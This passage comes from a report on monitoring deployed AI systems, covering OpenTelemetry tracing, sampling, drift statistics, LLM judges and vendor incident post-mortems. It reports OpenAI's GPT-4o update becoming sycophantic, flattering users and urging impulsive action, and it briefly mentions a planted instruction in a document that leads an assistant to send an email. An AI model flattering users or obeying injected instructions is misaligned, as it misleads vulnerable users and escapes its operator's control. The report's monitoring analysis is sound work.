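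| 3 | 1 | 0.4 s | The search returns the invoice and the contact note |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 s | The model asks the mail tool to send the invoice |
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 s | The mail tool sends it |
| 6 | 1 | 1.7 s | The model writes the reply |

An analyst can work backwards from the email. The address in span 5 matches the one the model supplied in span 4, so the mail tool worked correctly. The same address appears in the contact note from span 3, and the user never typed it. The operator then knows that the model relied on an old note, and could require the assistant to ask before using an address the user hasn't given.

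The hospital can use traces too, for instance to find out why a prediction arrived late. It needs them less because every prediction goes through the same few steps, and one row can hold the results of every step.

A trace contains only the steps that the software is set up to record. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, also points out that the spans in a trace don't expose a model's private reasoning. For example, if a model uses an old address instead of asking the user for the current one, the trace shows that it used the old address but not why it didn't ask.

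### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats for telemetry. Its semantic conventions set shared names for fields, so a token count from one company's software means the same thing in another company's dashboard. The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, searches, tool calls and agent activity.

These conventions aren't finished. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and that the new repository had no official release by August 21. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) lists no stable release in its monthly summaries up to October. According to Greptime (2026), the core concepts have settled but names and structures may still change. Version 1.41, for example, changed how tool spans are named and split one kind of agent span into two. A program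 that searches for the old form would miss newer records, so both invented records include a format version.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of every model call to include the type of operation and the name of the provider. Software should add the conversation identifier and the requested model if it has them, and the conventions recommend recording the responding model and the token counts. Prompts, replies, system instructions, tool arguments, tool results and lists of retrieved documents are opt-in, so the operator has to turn on their recording.

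With the default settings, the trace of the invoice would show that a mail tool ran for 1.2 seconds without an error, but it wouldn't include the address. Even if the operator turned on recording of retrieved documents, the format requires only each document's identifier and relevance score, so the operator would still have to save a copy of the contact note.

OpenTelemetry gives operators three ways to handle content. They can leave it out, which is the default. They can put it on the spans, which suits test environments and systems with little traffic. Or they can store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which the project recommends for production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data. Separate storage lets an engineer look up response times without being able to read anyone's conversations. But the project hasn't yet documented a common way to write those references,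 so each operator has to devise and maintain one.

Software advertised as following the conventions may not follow them. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, Groves (2026) describes faults in popular tools. Some use nonstandard field names, and others use the right names but send numbers as text. If a dashboard queries a field under the wrong name, it displays zero and raises no error. The operator might then conclude that the assistant used no tokens or, more dangerously, that its tools never failed. Groves calls his ranking of the tools personal, and his employer sells a competing product, but anyone can verify these faults in the raw output. He recommends checking it instead of relying on a supplier's claim of compatibility.

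### How much data there is

Suppose a sepsis record takes 1 kB, an ordinary conversation record takes 20 kB, and the full trace of a session with tools takes another 2 MB.

| Records | Number a day | Size of each | Total a day | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis predictions | 2,000 | 1 kB | 2 MB | 0.73 GB |
| Assistant conversations | 1,000,000 | 20 kB | 20 GB | 7.3 TB |
| Traces of tool sessions | 50,000 | 2 MB | 100 GB | 36.5 TB |

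The assistant produces 120 GB of data a day, 60,000 times as much as the alert. Tool sessions are 5% of the conversations but produce 83% of the data, mostly because of repetition. At each step, an agent usually resends the whole session so far to the model. If a session starts with 50 kB of instructions and files, and each of 20 steps adds 5 kB, the model receives about 2 MB, but only 150 kB of that is distinct. An operator could store each piece once and link to it, but losing one piece would then damage the record of every later step.

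A month of the assistant's data is 3.6 TB, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The larger costs come from indexing the data for quick searches, keeping backups, protecting private text and having people review the data. If each reviewer read 200 conversations a day, the operator would need 5,000 reviewers to read everything. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of significant monitoring costs, particularly for long agent tasks, but Rao and colleagues don't report any amounts.

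### Full capture, random samples and alarms

The hospital should keep every record, because storage costs it almost nothing and discarding records could lose labels that would reveal a fault in a small ward. The assistant's operator has a harder decision about which records to keep.

Recording everything preserves evidence for questions nobody has thought of yet. It also creates the largest collection of private text that a thief could steal or an employee could misuse, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the right record. *The Signal in the Storm* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes teams that collect more telemetry than ever but still struggle to work out what broke, where and why.

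A random sample is much smaller and works well for common events. If the operator keeps 1% of conversations, it stores 10,000 a day in about 1.2 GB. If the assistant refuses 2% of requests, the sample will contain about 200 refusals, with a typical sampling error of about 14. But the sample will contain only about one of the day's 100 harmful conversations. When the user complains about her invoice, there is a 99% chance that the operator has discarded the record.

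The software has to sample whole conversations. If it kept one span in ten at random, all six spans of the invoice trace would survive only one time in a million. OpenTelemetry recommends making fields such as the operation, provider and requested model available when a span starts, so that software can use them to decide whether to keep it. But at that point nobody knows whether the request will fail or do harm.

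An operator can instead hold each trace temporarily and keep it only if a detector raises an alarm. This is feasible because, if a tool session lasts ten minutes, about 350 are in progress at any moment and their traces take up about 700 MB. But a detector with 90% recall misses ten of the 100 harmful conversations each day, and their traces would be deleted. The operator could not discover these misses or test a better detector on past traffic. The invoice conversation had a harm score of 0.02, so its trace would be deleted too.

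The operator could fix part of this by combining the methods, keeping all flagged conversations and 1% of the rest. A missed harmful conversation would appear in the unflagged sample about once every ten days, and each one that reviewers found would represent roughly 100 others. The resulting estimate of misses would be rough, but better than assuming there are none.

To cover late complaints, the operator could keep everything for a week, which takes 840 GB, and then delete all but the flagged conversations and the random sample. The user complained after four days, so an analyst would still find her trace.

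### Retention and redaction

How long to keep records depends on how late people may need them. The hospital has to keep predictions for more than a week so that it still has them when the outcomes arrive. It needs at least a year of records to compare this winter with last winter. The assistant's operator could keep a 1 kB record of versions, times and errors for every conversation for a year, which would take 365 GB, and delete the text much sooner. The law may require longer retention for some uses.

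An operator that relies on sampling to limit private data could discard a trace and still have the conversation. In OpenTelemetry's design, the code that sends content to separate storage should run even when sampling drops the trace.

The hospital can redact identifying details fairly easily because it knows which column holds the patient's name. In a conversation, private details can appear anywhere. A program can find most email addresses by their form, but it may not recognise that a story about a manager at a small school identifies a real person. Rao and colleagues cite Mireshghallah and others, who found that detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit storytelling. They also cite a warning from Chan and others that the times and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify its user even without a name.

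Redaction can also destroy the evidence. If a program replaces every address in the invoice trace with "[EMAIL]", the analyst can no longer tell that the assistant used the wrong one. A consistent code for each address, such as "Address A" and "Address B", would hide the addresses but still show that they differ. The operator could store the key to the codes separately and let only a few investigators use it.

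Some business customers forbid a supplier to keep their data. The operator can still run detectors while a conversation is in memory and save only the scores, versions and error counts. Suppose these customers account for 20% of the assistant's traffic. If harm is equally common among them, the operator will have no text to investigate for 20 of the 100 harmful conversations each day. That assumption may be wrong, because law firms and banks may use the assistant quite differently from other customers, and the operator can't check it without the text. The operator could ask these customers to store their own logs and share the relevant ones after an incident.

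### Who can see which part

Many companies build products on a model that another company runs, and neither company sees everything. If the assistant's operator rents its model, the operator knows what it sent, what came back and which tools its own software ran. It may not know whether the supplier changed the model under the same name, passed the request to another company or filtered the reply. The supplier can see requests from many customers, so it may notice an attack that looks like an isolated oddity to each of them. But it doesn't know what happened after the reply, such as whether the email reached the right accountant.

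Even basic fields can be unreliable. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the provider's name is based on the information available to the software and may differ from the company that supplies the model. It helps to log both the requested model and the model that responded, along with the supplier's identifier for each response. If something goes wrong, the operator can then ask the supplier to look up that response, provided the supplier still has it.

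Participants in the NIST workshops called this problem "information asymmetry in monitoring". Rao and colleagues found that logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Workshop participants also raised the case of employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no log.

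A hospital that buys its sepsis alert may be equally unable to inspect the model, but it can use outcome labels to measure its errors without the supplier's help. An operator without outcome labels depends much more on knowing what happened inside the service.

Even a single company may keep separate logs of the assistant's conversations, searches, tool calls and safety filters on different machines. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier and cite Biswas, who argues that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. The evidence shows that fragmented logging exists, but not how often it ruins an investigation. The workshop drew fewer comments on this kind of technical monitoring than on most other topics, though that may reflect who attended.

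### Faults that make a log useless

A missing version number is probably the easiest logging fault to overlook until someone needs the log. Suppose the operator rolls out new instructions to half its users, and complaints among them rise from 1% to 2%. Without the version in each record, the operator sees only that complaints have risen to 1.5% overall, and may start looking for a change in its users. The usual sign of this fault is a shift that begins on a particular day and has no visible cause. The hospital would face the same problem if it updated its model one ward at a time.

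Broken links between steps show up as tool calls with no parent, or as conversations that mention an email but contain no mail span. Links often break where one program starts another without passing on the trace identifier. Groves warns that one component that doesn't follow the conventions can break the whole chain. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes a related case where an engineer can see that a request failed but can't tell which lines of an ordinary log belong to it. Matching lines to requests by time works on a quiet system, but the assistant starts about 12 conversations a second, too many for this to work reliably.

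Truncating the logged input can make a sensible action look inexplicable. If the software saves only the first 5,000 characters of each document, the log will omit a planted instruction on the last page, and an assistant that sent an email because of it will appear to have done so for no reason. Signs of truncation include many records of exactly the same length and stored text that is too short for the token count. If the model received 6,200 tokens and the stored text comes to only 1,500, most of the input is missing. The opposite mistake is to save the whole conversation as the user saw it when the software had dropped the early messages to fit the model's limit. The log would then contain an instruction that the model never received.

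Records can also disappear or appear twice. A program that collects log files has to save its position in each file, or a restart may lose or duplicate entries (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Groves found that some add-on tools create a second span for a step that the main software has already recorded. Duplicates inflate the counts and may lead an analyst to think that the assistant sent the same email twice. Missing records are harder to notice because an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry (2026) notes in a post on missing telemetry.

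Comparing logs with an independent count exposes many of these faults. The hospital can compare the number of predictions with the number of patients on its wards. The assistant's operator can compare its model calls with the supplier's bill, and its mail spans with the mail server's own list of sent messages. The operator can also pick twenty old tool sessions each month and ask an engineer who wasn't involved to reconstruct them. If the engineer can't work out where an email went and where the address came from, the operator can fix the logging before a customer complains.

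## Detecting drift and falling quality

With reliable logs, an operator can look for a fall in quality. The hospital can count the sepsis alert's errors once it knows what happened to the patients, and until then it can check whether the data have changed. The assistant's operator never learns the outcomes, so it has to rely on comparisons, after first deciding which features of conversations it can compare.

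### Counting errors when outcomes arrive

An error rate is the most direct measure of quality, but it can't be calculated until outcomes are known. Suppose a software update causes lactate values to be sent in the wrong units, and the alert's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The hospital needs a week to get all the outcomes for the first day, and by then the alert has made about 420 extra errors.

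The outcomes also arrive at different times. A doctor may diagnose sepsis the day after a prediction, but the hospital can't conclude that a patient stayed free of it until the week is over. If the team computes the error rate from whatever outcomes it has so far, the data will contain too many sepsis patients. The team should wait to compute a day's error rate until it has an outcome for every prediction made that day.

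Even complete outcome records can mislead if doctors act on the alerts. Suppose 60 of a day's 2,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alert flags 45 of them and misses 15. It also flags 85 patients who would not develop sepsis. The second column below shows what the hospital would record if early treatment prevented sepsis in 15 of those 45 patients.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents 15 cases |
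|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 60 | 45 |
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 45 | 30 |
| Alerts not followed by sepsis | 85 | 100 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 15 |
| Apparent error rate | 5.0% | 5.75% |
| Apparent recall | 75% | 67% |

The alert appears to have got worse in the second column, even though the model is the same and the patients are better off. If the team retrains the model on these records, it will learn that patients like those 15 are at low risk. It may then stop flagging them, leaving them untreated.

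The hospital can't fully correct this problem. Its log records when patients received antibiotics, so an analyst can examine treated patients separately, but nobody knows which of them would have developed sepsis without them. The number of missed cases is more dependable, because no alert prompted anyone to treat those patients. Before launch, the hospital can also record the model's predictions without showing them to staff, which gives it a baseline that alerts haven't affected. After launch, it could only repeat this by withholding warnings from patients who may need them.

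Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as hard to capture in monitoring. The assistant has these loops too. If it handles tax questions badly, users may stop asking them, and complaints will fall even though its answers have not improved.

### Two drift statistics

The hospital can test for drift while it waits for outcomes. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the relationship the model learned no longer holds. The two most familiar statistics detect only changes in a distribution, such as that of patients' ages.

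The population stability index (PSI) compares how two datasets are spread across the same bins. If p is a bin's share of the current data and q is its share of the reference data, then:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The Σ means the team adds up the results for all the bins. Suppose 50% of last year's patients were 65 or older, and 60% of this month's are. The older group contributes (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.0182. The younger group contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.0223. The PSI is therefore about 0.041.

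Many teams follow a convention from credit scoring, in which a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 counts as a large shift. An even split would have to become about 66/34 to reach 0.1 and 74/26 to reach 0.25. These cut-offs don't correspond to any particular number of wrong predictions, and they can mislead in small groups. With ten bins and a large reference dataset, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.005 for 2,000 patients but about 0.18 for a ward of 50, so the ward could appear to be drifting on most days.

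The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples without grouping values into bins. With heart rates, for example, a program calculates the share of patients in each sample at or below every possible rate. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any one rate. If both samples contain n independent patients from the same population, this largest gap will exceed about 1.358 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time.

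This critical distance is about 0.043 for two samples of 2,000 and 0.0019 for two samples of 1,000,000. Suppose heart rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute. At one hospital with samples of 2,000, the average would have to move by about 1.6 beats per minute to reach the critical distance. If 500 such hospitals pool their data, a move of 0.07 beats per minute is enough, so the test would raise an alarm over a difference no doctor would care about.

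Running many tests causes a similar problem. If the hospital checks all 40 fields every night at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms each time when nothing has changed. The team can divide the 5% among the 40 fields, which raises the critical distance for 2,000 patients from 0.043 to 0.061. It may still get too many alarms if the same patients appear on several days, because their readings aren't independent.

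At high volume, it makes more sense to decide how large a change matters and ignore anything smaller, even if it is statistically significant. PSI cut-offs work roughly this way because they don't change with sample size.

### Why changed inputs may be harmless

Even a large drift in the inputs may have little effect on the predictions. Suppose the alert is wrong for 4% of patients under 65 and 6% of older patients. When the share of older patients rises from 50% to 60%, the overall error rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.2%. The hospital might also change how it codes insurance types, which would give that field a very high PSI even if the model barely uses it.

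Concept drift is more dangerous because it may not show up in the PSI. If a new drug lowers patients' temperatures without curing their infections, the alert may miss more cases while the PSI for temperature barely rises. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check a field, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model still works.

Teams can reduce pointless alarms by giving more weight to the fields that most affect the score. They can also track the scores themselves. If the alert normally flags 130 patients a day and suddenly flags 300, something has probably gone wrong, even if none of the 40 fields looks unusual on its own.

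### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods estimate the error rate before any outcomes arrive, and one does this using the model's own scores. If the scores are well calibrated, about 41% of patients who score 0.41 will develop sepsis, so an alert for such a patient has a 59% chance of being wrong. For a patient who scores 0.02, the decision not to alert has a 2% chance of being wrong.

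The team can add up these chances. Suppose the 130 patients with alerts have an average score of 0.35, and the other 1,870 have an average of 0.008. The expected number of errors is 130 × 0.65 plus 1,870 × 0.008, which comes to about 100, or 5% of the day's predictions. If the patients become harder to judge and more scores fall near the alert threshold, the estimate will rise immediately.

Estimating errors from scores works only while the scores stay calibrated, and concept drift can break that calibration. Suppose a new infection causes sepsis in 40 patients whose readings look normal. Their scores are low, so the estimate stays at 100 errors while the real number is 140.

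Another method reweights data from past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. If 60% of current patients are 65 or older, the team gives patients of that age in last year's data 60% of the weight and gets the estimate of 5.2% from the earlier example. This assumes that the error rate within each age group hasn't changed. It also requires last year's data to include patients like the current ones. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the team can't learn how well the alert works there by reweighting data from adults.

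The hospital can check either estimate against outcomes a week later, although treatment will have changed some of them. If an estimate repeatedly disagrees with the outcomes, the hospital should stop relying on it. Naveed and colleagues list validating such proxies among their six directions for future work. An operator without outcomes can't do this check, and the assistant has no calibrated score to start from.

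### The same statistics applied to text

The drift statistics carry over easily to language models, because software can turn a conversation into numbers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, mentions that LLM observability tools have converged on the KS test for continuous measures and PSI for discrete ones. The assistant's operator could apply the KS test to reply length and PSI to the mix of languages.

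These measures are easy to compute and can catch crude faults. If the share of refusals jumps from 2% to 6% overnight, the operator should investigate. But with a million conversations a day, the KS test will raise an alarm when the distribution of reply lengths shifts by as little as 0.0019, which a school holiday could easily cause. The operator can avoid such alarms by testing 2,000 random conversations, or by ignoring changes below a minimum size, as the hospitals do.

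The operator can compare the meaning of requests using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. It can sort last month's requests into, say, 50 groups of similar embeddings, place this week's requests in the same groups and compute a PSI. It could also train a small classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no drift.

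Either method could show that users have started asking about medicine doses, but not whether the answers are right. A reply that gives a customer 14 days to return a coat has almost the same embedding as one that gives her 30 days, though only one matches the shop's policy.

### Rerunning fixed test prompts

The hospital's drift tests assume that patients change while the model stays the same. A rented language model can change too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes suppliers that update a model's weights, safety policies or servers while customers continue to reach it at the same address. After an update, the model may be less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or produce output that another program can no longer read. The paper proposes that customers manage these updates themselves, as they would a new version of any other software they depend on.

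An operator can detect such changes by sending the same test prompts every night, because any difference in the answers must then come from the system or from chance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023. They found large changes on several tasks, but the same version also gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they repeated a question. If the assistant's operator has 500 test prompts and this rate is 7%, it should expect about 35 changed answers even if the model has not changed, and should treat only about 47 or more as a likely sign of change. At 2.8%, it should expect 14 changed answers and treat 22 or more as a likely sign.

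The operator has to measure this baseline on its own prompts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) shows how much work that can take. The study used two models, two temperature settings (which control how random the choice of words is), five kinds of prompt and three ways of repeating them. The researchers ran each combination of model and prompt 30 times in one dataset and 20 times in another. They left out refusals, which makes sense for a study of wording, but an operator should include them because it also wants to detect a rise in refusals.

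A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. However, none of the earlier studies the paper discusses stated how small a change its measurement could detect.

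Log probabilities reveal smaller changes. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible words, and these numbers can shift slightly even when the chosen word stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked them with hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses through which customers use a model) from ten providers for more than four months. Each request asked for only one token to save money, and the experiment collected over 1.7 million responses.

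Researchers identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. The changes are hard to confirm. When the researchers asked about them, two providers declined to share details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

The researchers also tested their method on models with small, deliberate changes. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a detector scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.915, and two alternatives scored 0.878 and 0.670. The uncertainty ranges for the top two scores overlap, so the result is clearer evidence of the method's low cost than of greater accuracy.

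This kind of test shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has improved. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a model's parameters are the same as before, so the alarm would go off whether the supplier had fixed a dangerous flaw or damaged the model. To judge quality, the operator would still need graded answers to test prompts, which would cover only the tasks someone thought to include.

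### LLM judges on sampled conversations

The operator can estimate how well the assistant handles real requests by having an LLM judge grade a random sample of its replies. This is the closest equivalent to the hospital's error rate, but the judge also makes mistakes, so the share of replies it marks as poor can differ from the share that are actually poor.

Suppose 4% of replies are poor, and the judge flags 90% of the poor ones and 5% of the good ones. It will flag 3.6% of all replies correctly and 4.8% wrongly, for a total of 8.4%. An operator who treated that total as the share of poor replies would think they were about twice as common as they are. If people have graded enough conversations to establish the judge's two rates, the operator can correct the total by subtracting 5% and dividing the result by 85%, the difference between the two rates, which gives 4%.

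The uncorrected figure can still reveal a trend, though it understates the size of the change. If poor replies double from 4% to 8%, the judge will flag 11.8% of replies, an increase of only about 40%. With 1,000 sampled conversations a day, flags would rise from 84 to 118, well beyond the daily variation of about nine.

A more serious problem is that the judge itself can drift. Suppose its supplier updates it, and it now flags 9% of good replies. The total flagged will rise to 12.2% even though the assistant's replies are as good as before, and the operator will probably blame the assistant. To avoid this mistake, the operator can keep a few hundred conversations that people have graded and run the judge on them every day. If the judge's grades change, the judge has drifted.

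A judge's accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. A judge that can recognise a rude reply may be unable to detect one that misstates the shop's 30-day return period unless the operator supplies the policy. Operators therefore have to measure the judge's accuracy on their own conversations, separately for each kind of failure they want to detect.

Users' ratings, complaints and next actions are another signal of quality. Someone who asks the same question three times probably didn't get a good answer. But users can also approve of poor answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering, although users in early tests had liked it.

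### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for users who were in distress or relied on the model emotionally.

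The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a new reward signal, a score that determines which replies a model learns to produce more often. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had run four kinds of check before launch. Offline evaluations tested skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. Experts talked with the model. Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small group of users the new model and compared its ratings and usage with those of the old one. The offline results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

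Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy to test their concern, even though its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If users rate flattery highly, training will encourage it and the more flattering model will then score better on that measure. An independent measure, such as a judge that checks whether the model agrees with a user's false claim, might have exposed the problem.

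OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and personality, even when A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem consists of testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

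### Anthropic's three serving faults

In OpenAI's case, the users' ratings were misleading. A few months later, by contrast, Anthropic's users noticed a problem that its evaluations had missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models; the models themselves hadn't changed.

The first fault began on August 5, when the software started misrouting about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Some users were affected much more because the software tended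 to send their later messages to the same wrong server.

The second fault began on August 25 and occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might get Thai characters in the reply, or a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. The third fault involved a fast method for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

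Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, engineers' spot checks and small trial releases. The evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had complained since early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

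An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose 4% of replies are normally poor, but half are poor when the request is misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share of poor replies only from 4.0% to about 4.4%, too little to notice in a daily sample of 1,000 conversations. Misrouting 16% would raise it to about 11%. If the log recorded which servers handled each request, an analyst could compare the groups and see the difference between 4% and 50% after grading a few dozen conversations from the affected servers.

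Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, though the fix didn't reach every platform until September 18. Between September 2 and September 12, it reversed the changes that caused the other two faults. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, developed evaluations that better distinguished working from broken software, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

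The character test is essentially a narrow-system check, because a program can count Thai characters in English conversations without understanding either language. The routing fault had no such signature, and a detector built for one of these problems would not have caught the other.

### Similar cases in 2026

Better evaluations didn't prevent another episode at Anthropic the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes the company made to the product. On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it told the model to keep its text very short, and the quality of its code fell.

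At first, neither the evaluations nor employees' own use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints again looked like random variation. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The instruction about length had gone through weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations.

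By April 20, Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes. It promised to have more employees use the same version as the public, and to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some distrusted the company's explanation. A company that relies on customers to detect faults can therefore lose subscribers and trust, though these reports don't establish how many users the faults affected.

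Simple counting can help detect drift. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes user complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen several odd references to goblins asked colleagues to check for them, and they found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch.

PSI would have missed this. If 0.1% of replies had contained the word before the launch, the rise would give a PSI of only about 0.002. But in a million conversations, the word would appear in 2,750 replies instead of 1,000, far more than chance could explain. The same high volume that makes the KS test too sensitive lets an operator detect a rare quirk, if the operator knows what to count. Testing every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 at the 5% level instead would produce about 2,500 false alarms.

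Breaking the count down by group helped OpenAI find the cause. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Investigators then found that a reward signal for this personality favoured replies with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had spread from there to replies without the personality.

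All four problems began with a change the developer had made. That may partly reflect which problems companies choose to write about, since a gradual shift in users' requests is a less obvious subject for a post-mortem. These are also the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. Still, they suggest that operators of language models should monitor their own updates at least as closely as their users' behaviour.

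### Retraining, rollback and prompt changes

The right response depends on whether the world or the system has changed. If a new treatment has altered what the hospital's readings mean, the team needs to retrain the model on recent patients. Restoring last year's version wouldn't help, because it learned the old relationship. If accuracy fell after a faulty update, the team can restore the previous version without retraining.

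Retraining is practical for the sepsis alert because new outcomes arrive every week. The hospital would record up to 1,800 sepsis cases in a month. Before switching models, the team can run the new one silently beside the old one and compare their predictions for the same patients. It should do this even when the need for retraining seems obvious, because the recent records may include many patients whose treatment prevented sepsis.

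Developers of general-purpose models also retrain them, but they usually need a quicker remedy first.

| Response | When it helps | Speed in these cases | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Instructions can suppress the behaviour | OpenAI acted on the day the sycophancy became clear | Quality falls elsewhere |
| Roll back the model | A recent update caused the problem | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Users lose the update's improvements |
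| Repair the serving software | The model is sound but its software isn't | Two weeks for Anthropic's routing fix to reach every platform | The repair exposes another bug |
| Change the rewards or training data | The cause lies in training | The benefit comes with a later model | The next model is already in training |

OpenAI ran into the last risk with the goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the same behavior. OpenAI had to suppress the behavior in Codex, its programming tool, by adding an instruction.

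Changing a prompt is a fast repair, but it can also cause new problems. Anthropic added a single instruction to a prompt telling the model to write less, and this made the model worse at programming. An operator should therefore rerun its fixed prompts and its LLM judge after every repair, even one that seems too small to matter.

An operator that rents its model has fewer options. It can change its own instructions immediately, but it can return to an older model only if the supplier still offers one, and it can't retrain a model whose weights it doesn't control. It can prepare by keeping a second model available and running the same nightly tests on both. The operator will then know which tasks the second model can handle if the main one gets worse.

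## Detecting harmful outputs and setting alarm thresholds

An operator can judge the assistant's average quality from 1,000 sampled conversations a day, but on nine days out of ten that sample will contain no harmful conversations. To find most of the 100 harmful conversations among a day's 1,000,000, the operator needs a detector that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation. The operator then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm, and decide what to do with the conversations that reach it.

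### Rules, classifiers, probes and judges

A rule is a condition that an engineer writes by hand, such as "flag any reply that contains a credit card number". According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company and its search provider act against some illegal content by its web address, which is one such rule. Rules need only the text, and anyone can see why one raised an alarm. They work badly when the meaning depends on context. A list of violent words will flag a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process and miss a threat that uses none of them.

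To train a classifier, people label thousands of texts as acceptable or unacceptable, and a training program adjusts a model until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the written policy behind those labels, so the developer has to retrain the classifier if the policy changes.

For chatbots, the classifier is often a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares four guard models, including Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. All four read only text, so an operator that rents its main model can still use them.

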